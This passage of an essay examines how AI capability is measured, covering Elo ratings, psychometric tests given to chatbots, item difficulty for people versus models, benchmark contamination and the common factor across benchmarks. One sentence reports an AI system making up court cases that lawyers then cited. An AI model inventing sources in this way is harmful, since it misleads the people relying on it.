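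The tie shows that the bots have caught up with this team on these questions, but not whether either side is close to the best possible forecast, because the future is partly unpredictable. If an event has a 70% chance, even the best forecaster can only say 70%. One who says 65% will score just 0.56 points lower per question on average, and luck moves the difference on a single question by about 10 points. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take around 1,400 such questions.

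The ceiling in a forecasting contest is the limit of what anyone could have predicted, and results become noisy well before contestants reach it. Harder questions, such as ones about events several years away, would leave more room for skill. But the results would take years to arrive, and the systems would be obsolete by then. The contest also measures only forecasting. A system that ties with professionals at predicting elections and interest rates may be much better or worse than they are at designing an experiment.

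### Head-to-head ratings

In chess, players need no answer key because they test each other. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating gap / 400))

This is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of a question. One unit of ability is about 174 rating points, and the scale has no maximum. But a player who is far ahead runs into the same problem as the child on the easy test. The table ignores draws:

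| Lead over the opponent | Expected score | Standard error after 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 35 points |
| 400 points | 90.9% | 60 points |
| 800 points | 99.0% | 175 points |
| 1,200 points | 99.9% | 550 points |

A player with an 800-point Elo lead already wins 99 games in 100. Extending the lead by another 400 points adds less than one win per 100 games, although the same 400-point gain would take a player from an even match to winning 10 games in 11.

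Measuring further gains therefore requires stronger opponents. Suppose a developer wants to check a 1,200-point lead over a weak opponent and can run 600 games. Playing them all against that opponent gives a standard error of about 225 points. If the developer instead adds five opponents between the two, spaced 200 points apart, and runs 100 games between each of the six neighboring pairs, the standard error falls to about 100 points. The only opponents near the level of the world's strongest system are its rivals and its own earlier versions.

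The chain assumes that strength is a single quantity, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C even more often, which does not always hold. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained a program that won over 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player, by luring it into a particular kind of mistake, yet amateurs could beat the new program. A rating ranks players by their results against a given pool and is weak evidence of how they will do against a new opponent who plays differently. Ratings from different pools, or from the same pool years apart, are comparable only if some players link them.

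Games also have a ceiling, since no one can do better than perfect play. In chess, where perfect play probably leads to a draw, two perfect players would get equal ratings even if one needed a second per move and the other a year.

The website Arena rates chatbots by users' votes instead of by rules. Users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous systems and vote for the one they prefer. This works for any subject, but the votes reflect tone and layout as well as accuracy. When both answers to a difficult physics question look right to the voter, the vote depends on something other than the physics. A system that is much better at physics will win only about half of these comparisons, and its rating will stay level with the other system's.

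## Whether tests built for people measure the same thing in AI systems

AI developers often give their systems exams written for people. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's scores on the SAT, the GRE and the LSAT with those of human test-takers. The talent searches also gave a test to a group it was not designed for, and they had supporting evidence, such as the questions' similar order of difficulty at both ages and the children's later careers. Two position papers disagree about how much of human testing applies to machines.

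### The case for borrowing methods

In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that AI developers should adopt the statistics behind modern exams, especially item response theory and adaptive testing. The usual benchmark score, the percentage of correct answers, counts every question equally, although some are much harder than others and some are faulty. Benchmarks can also be expensive to run. Testing one model on HELM, a large collection of tests, takes over 4,000 hours of processor time or costs about $10,000.

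Better statistical methods help with both problems. Zhuang and colleagues cite a study in which 50 well-chosen questions ranked AI systems almost the same way as the full set of nearly 1,000. The same methods can help find faulty questions, because weak systems answer them correctly more often than strong ones do. In one reading test, the worst question, about falling demand for rentals, had an annotation error. A system that solves very hard questions but fails easy ones may have seen the hard ones before.

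Proponents of using psychometric methods on AI systems expect them to work because AI systems resemble one another, as human brains do. Most language models share an architecture, a training objective and much of their data, so their results vary in regular ways. But proponents accept that a question's difficulty depends on who is answering it, and that AI may eventually need its own "Machine Psychometrics".

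### The case against borrowing tests

*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving AI systems tests built for people to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

To build a test, psychologists define a trait, write questions that should reflect it, give the questions to a sample of people, and check whether the answers correlate as the theory predicts. Sühr and colleagues argue that this check gives a score meaning only for the population the sample came from. In an AI system, the questions may relate to the trait differently, or the system may have no comparable trait. They therefore want evidence of measurement invariance before anyone interprets the system's score as a measure of a human trait.

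They illustrate this with a personality questionnaire. In a sample of 470 people, open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in answers to one item ("Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things"). When they gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, open-mindedness explained 6% of the variation in its answers to that item.

This experiment is weaker than it looks because the human figure describes differences between people, while the GPT-4 figure describes differences between repeated runs of one model. If one person took the questionnaire 100 times, most of the variation in their answers would presumably be chance error, and open-mindedness would explain little of it too. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, but they report that the questionnaire also failed when they had models answer as different characters.

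They also say that nobody would use the SAT to assess young children, because it was built for older adolescents. But the talent searches used it for twelve-year-olds, and later evidence largely justified doing so. This history supports asking for evidence before trusting a test on a group it wasn't built for, rather than ruling the test out in advance.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) had already distinguished between using psychometric principles and giving AI systems ready-made human tests. Zhuang and colleagues mostly recommend using the principles, and estimating how hard each question is from AI systems' own answers. Sühr and colleagues want new tests for AI, built with the same care as human ones.

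Zhuang and colleagues suggest adapting human questionnaires to measure personality and attitudes in AI systems, but Sühr and colleagues disagree. The two groups also disagree about how alike AI systems are. Sühr and colleagues doubt that a benchmark measures the same thing even in two language models if their developers trained them on different material. For example, MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so extra training in law could raise a model's average considerably, but few people would call the model more intelligent for it.

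### What an IQ means for a chatbot

CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* is a typical report of a chatbot's IQ. The scores come from TrackingAI, a website that gives AI models both a public test from Mensa Norway and a test that it has not published:

| Model | Public test | Unpublished test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| Meta Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
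| OpenAI GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |

o3's score of 136 can legitimately be read to mean that it answered about as many of these questions correctly as a person with that score. If the norms are right, fewer than 1% of people would do better on this test.

o3's score of 136 can't be an IQ in the usual sense, because a deviation IQ depends on a person's age group, and o3 has none. In a person, an IQ of 136 also supports predictions about vocabulary, schoolwork and much else, because these are correlated in people. For o3, each of those predictions would need separate evidence. Even on another test of pattern recognition, o3 scored 116. About 1 person in 7 scores above 116, compared with about 1 in 120 above 136.

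Jaš (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, takes the practice further by drawing a straight line through the best monthly scores on the public test. The line reaches an IQ of 170 in September 2026. Only about 1 in 650,000 people would exceed that level, so a norm sample would need millions of people to confirm it. The line also gives about 157 for April 2026, but Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reports a best score of 145 for that month. The IQ alone doesn't show whether AI progress has slowed or the test has too few hard questions to measure it.

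Norms based on AI systems instead of people would avoid some of these problems. In Zhuang and colleagues' approach, an ability of 1.6 means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the models used for calibration. But nobody knows what a representative sample of AI models would be. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals.

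Suppose 100 models have an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On an IQ-style scale, a model with an ability of 2 scores 130. If someone then uploads 100 copies of a weak model with an ability of −1, the average falls to −0.5 and the standard deviation to 0.87. The strong model now scores 143, although it has not changed.

The talent searches compared each child with real reference groups, college applicants and the other children in the search. AI evaluators can create a reference group by giving a known sample of people the same new questions they give the system, under the same conditions. They can then report what share of those people the system outperformed, without converting the result to an IQ.

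### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

A total score is easier to interpret when everyone finds roughly the same questions hard. On the 1981 SAT, question difficulties for seventh graders and high school students correlated at 0.95, so a school could reasonably guess from a child's score which kinds of problem the child could solve.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, made a similar comparison between people and 21 language models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5. They took questions whose difficulty for people was known from field tests, had the models answer them, and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for the models:

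| Test | Questions | Rank correlation of difficulties | Questions that about 90% of models solved | Same, among the hardest third for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 667 | 0.13 | 76% | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 36% | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 46% | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 55% | 32% |

These correlations are far below 0.95, but a ceiling effect accounts for some of the gap. On the medical exam, all or nearly all of the 21 models solved most of the questions. If 20 models solve one question and all 21 solve another, a single mistake determines which question ranks as harder. The SAT questions also had only three levels of human difficulty, which limits how high the correlation can go. But the ceiling effect can't explain the whole gap, because SAT mathematics had more questions that were easy for the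 models than the Cambridge test did and still had a higher correlation.

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reduced the ceiling problem by recording the probability a model gave to the correct answer, which can vary even when the model is always right. On one medical exam, the best correlation with human difficulty was 0.39 with this measure and 0.27 when answers were marked only right or wrong. The finer measure helped, but the ranking of questions by difficulty still differed considerably between models and people.

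In Li and colleagues' results, many questions that are hard for people were easy for the models. The reverse was rare, and there was no test on which most models failed more than about 1% of the questions for this reason. It may be rare because exam writers have little reason to include the odd tasks that language models get wrong, such as comparing 9.12 with 9.9, an example from Zhuang and colleagues.

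*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used 339 mathematics questions from the Korean university entrance exam, with official error rates based on hundreds of thousands of students. These error rates explained 27% of the variation in how often models solved each question when the models reasoned little, and 18% when they reasoned at length (correlations of about 0.5 and 0.4). With so many students, chance error in the human figures can't explain why the correlations aren't higher.

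Some pairs of models in the same study had nearly equal scores but opposite patterns of mistakes. One model failed mainly on questions that students also found hard, while the other solved the hardest questions and failed on easier ones. A company choosing between the two models by total score alone would miss this difference. The test was again too easy for the strongest models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%, or about two mistakes, which is too few to show a pattern.

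Results from other kinds of task vary. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) estimated difficulty from 32 models and found a correlation of 0.55 with the ratings of problems on the programming contest site Codeforces. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used results from thousands of models and found that difficulty for models had little relation to school grade, expert ratings or question length on most tests, though none of these measures how often people solve a question. By contrast, *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) used sentences that lead readers to a wrong first interpretation and found that the larger a model was, the more closely its order of difficulty matched people's. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) concludes from earlier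 studies that how closely difficulty for models matches difficulty for people depends heavily on the subject and the test.

Difficulty for one AI system is a better guide to difficulty for another than difficulty for people is. Kordi and colleagues checked their difficulty estimates on a family of models they had not used for calibration, and the models' accuracy fell steadily from the easiest questions to the hardest. Linking and adaptive testing of AI systems require difficulty estimates that carry over from one system to another in this way, but they don't require difficulties measured on people.

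Even among AI systems, the relative difficulty of problems can change with the language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' results on the same mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. On average, 48% of the problems were significantly harder or easier than in English, relative to the rest of the test. The average shift in difficulty was 1.14 units, enough to change the odds of success about threefold. Poor translations could explain some of this, but a difficulty estimated in English can't be assumed to hold in Swahili.

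To test whether an exam works similarly for people and AI models, researchers could compare how often people and models with the same total score answer each question correctly. They would need models that score well below the maximum. Until someone does this, an equal score on a human exam shows only that a person and a model solved the same number of questions.

### Questions a model may have seen

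Stanley's case for the SAT depended on the assumption that the children had not studied algebra, which was only roughly true. That assumption is much harder to defend for a language model, whose training data may include algebra textbooks, old exams and sometimes the test itself.

TrackingAI's results show why this is hard to judge from scores alone. All three models in the table above did better on the public test, perhaps because its questions had appeared in their training data. But the two tests may differ in difficulty or in how accurately they convert answers to IQs. A simple difference in norms would give every model about the same gap, but these gaps range from 9 to 31 points. Without published margins of error, we can't rule out chance either.

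A controlled experiment can do better. In *CleanScore* (2026), researchers deliberately leaked test questions to a model by training it on them, then compared its improvement on those questions with its improvement on others:

effect of the leak = change on leaked questions − change on unleaked questions

If accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on the leaked questions and from 60% to 65% on the others, the leak added 15 percentage points.

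The effect of the leak was difficult to measure even though the researchers fully controlled it. They registered in advance that one study would count only if the leak raised accuracy by at least 5 points on the exact wording the model had trained on. Accuracy fell by 22 points, so the study failed, and they had to correct the leak and start again. In another study, they leaked grade-school mathematics problems, and accuracy also rose by about 7 points on private mathematics problems that the model had not seen, but by only 1 or 2 points on science questions. The larger rise in mathematics could come from practice on similar problems, though it could also be chance.

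They also tried an analysis that picked out the questions on which the model had improved and checked whether the model had also improved on reworded versions. They rejected this analysis because most of the apparent effect came from selecting those questions.

Studies of existing models are also complicated because newer models are both more capable and more likely to have seen a benchmark. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that comparing models trained before and after a benchmark's release could not separate the two effects. A stable effect of exposure appeared only with a benchmark released midway through the period studied, so that exposed and unexposed models had similar ability. Exposure raised scores but seldom changed the ranking. If that holds generally, contamination distorts comparisons between AI systems and people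 more than comparisons among AI systems, because people don't get the same boost.

Exposure doesn't always have a visible effect. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) tested several versions of a small model, each trained on text up to a different year. If copies of a benchmark had leaked into the training text, versions trained on text from after its release should have assigned higher probability to the correct answers. They did not, although the yearly samples were too sparse to rule out leaks. Park and colleagues found no drop in GPT-5's accuracy on the Korean exam of November 2024, which took place about two months after the model's training data ended.

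That result is good evidence that GPT-5 had not simply memorised the Korean exam. But the model could still have trained on many similar problems, so its score does not show that it can solve an unfamiliar kind of problem. In this respect GPT-5 is more like the Korean students, who presumably also practised on past papers, than like Stanley's twelve-year-olds. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that tests of general ability in AI should leave out learned knowledge and measure how well a system acquires new skills. His ARC puzzles were an attempt to do this.

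AI researchers have a big advantage over psychologists here. A developer can train two copies of a model on data that differ only in whether they include algebra, then give both the same test, while no one can raise the same child twice, with and without algebra lessons. Sühr and colleagues recommend using this kind of control over training. *LeakScale* (2026) describes a smaller version of the idea, in which researchers invent associations that no model could infer, so a correct answer has to come from exposure. Training large models twice would be very expensive, and outsiders would need the developer's help.

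### Whether scores predict work elsewhere

The SAT's critics could wait to see what the children who took it did as adults. AI systems are replaced too quickly for such a long follow-up, so the equivalent evidence would be how well a system's scores predict its performance at work soon after the test.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took a step in this direction using a leaderboard from July 2026. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations (a configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or the use of software tools. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and tried to predict the scores on it:

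| Information used for the prediction | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors calculated from the other eleven | 81% |

The scores clearly reflect more than how new a model is. A buyer who knows a model's average on existing benchmarks can predict its result on a new one fairly well. But the eleven predictors included the other three work-like benchmarks, so the study does not show how well academic tests alone would predict the result. The benchmark being predicted also had set tasks and a scoring rule, and Zhu says the study leaves open whether scores predict professional work in realistic conditions.

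OpenAI found lower success rates on its employees' real tasks, which suggests that benchmark scores overstate what systems can do at work. But the scores could still rank systems correctly, even if they exaggerate every system's ability.

Exams for people can be especially misleading about what an AI system will do at work, because they don't test abilities that examiners take for granted. GPT-4 passed the American bar exam. Sühr and colleagues contrast such results with a case in which a judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing court cases that an AI system had made up. The bar exam doesn't need to check whether candidates invent cases, since very few people would, but for a language model this may matter more than anything the exam does test.

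This condition is partly met among benchmarks but largely untested beyond them. To test it, researchers could give several systems released at about the same time a random sample of a firm's actual assignments, have experts grade the results without knowing which system produced them, and check how well benchmark scores predicted the grades.

### The common factor across benchmarks

Some researchers think the pattern of scores shows that AI systems have a general ability. Systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, much as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models. In Zhu's data, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. *Quantifying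 construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews an earlier study that named its factor "Artificial General Ability", after the general factor in human intelligence.

On this view, twelve different tests would be unlikely to agree so closely if they measured nothing in common. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks may share something meaningful, but suggest that it could be little more than model size and the amount of training data. They also consider it circular to count a new benchmark as a test of intelligence because it correlates with older ones, since someone still has to show that the older ones measure intelligence.

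Age creates a similar problem in tests of children. In a group aged 6 to 16, vocabulary and running speed would correlate strongly because older children know more words and run faster. This is one reason a deviation IQ compares children only with others their age. For AI, the nearest equivalent of age is release date, which accounted for about half the variation in Zhu's first factor. When Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall.

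Release date is unlikely to explain the whole factor. If two otherwise unrelated benchmarks were each as strongly correlated with release date as the factor is, they would correlate with each other at about 0.5, but the average correlation in Zhu's data was 0.79. Model size doesn't fully explain the correlations between benchmarks either. According to Zhu, Kearns found that adjusting for it reduced the average correlation on another leaderboard from 0.64 to 0.48.

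It is clearer that a large factor exists than how many factors there are. An early study of 29 models identified three. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor was enough to explain scores on five benchmarks, but scores on a programming test and a test of advanced knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04. The factor analysis covered only 19 models. The 0.04 comes from a separate comparison that included pairs of tests with as few as five models in common, so it could easily be due to chance.

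The common factor is a good reason to think that a single index like Epoch's can rank current AI systems usefully. It doesn't show that the index measures what an IQ test measures in people, because a strong general factor can have different causes in different groups. Children's vocabulary scores predict their mathematics scores partly because the same child learned both. In language models, similar correlations may arise because developers who spend more on training usually improve everything at once. If a developer spent the whole budget on mathematics, the correlation could weaken, and the index would predict that model's other abilities less well.
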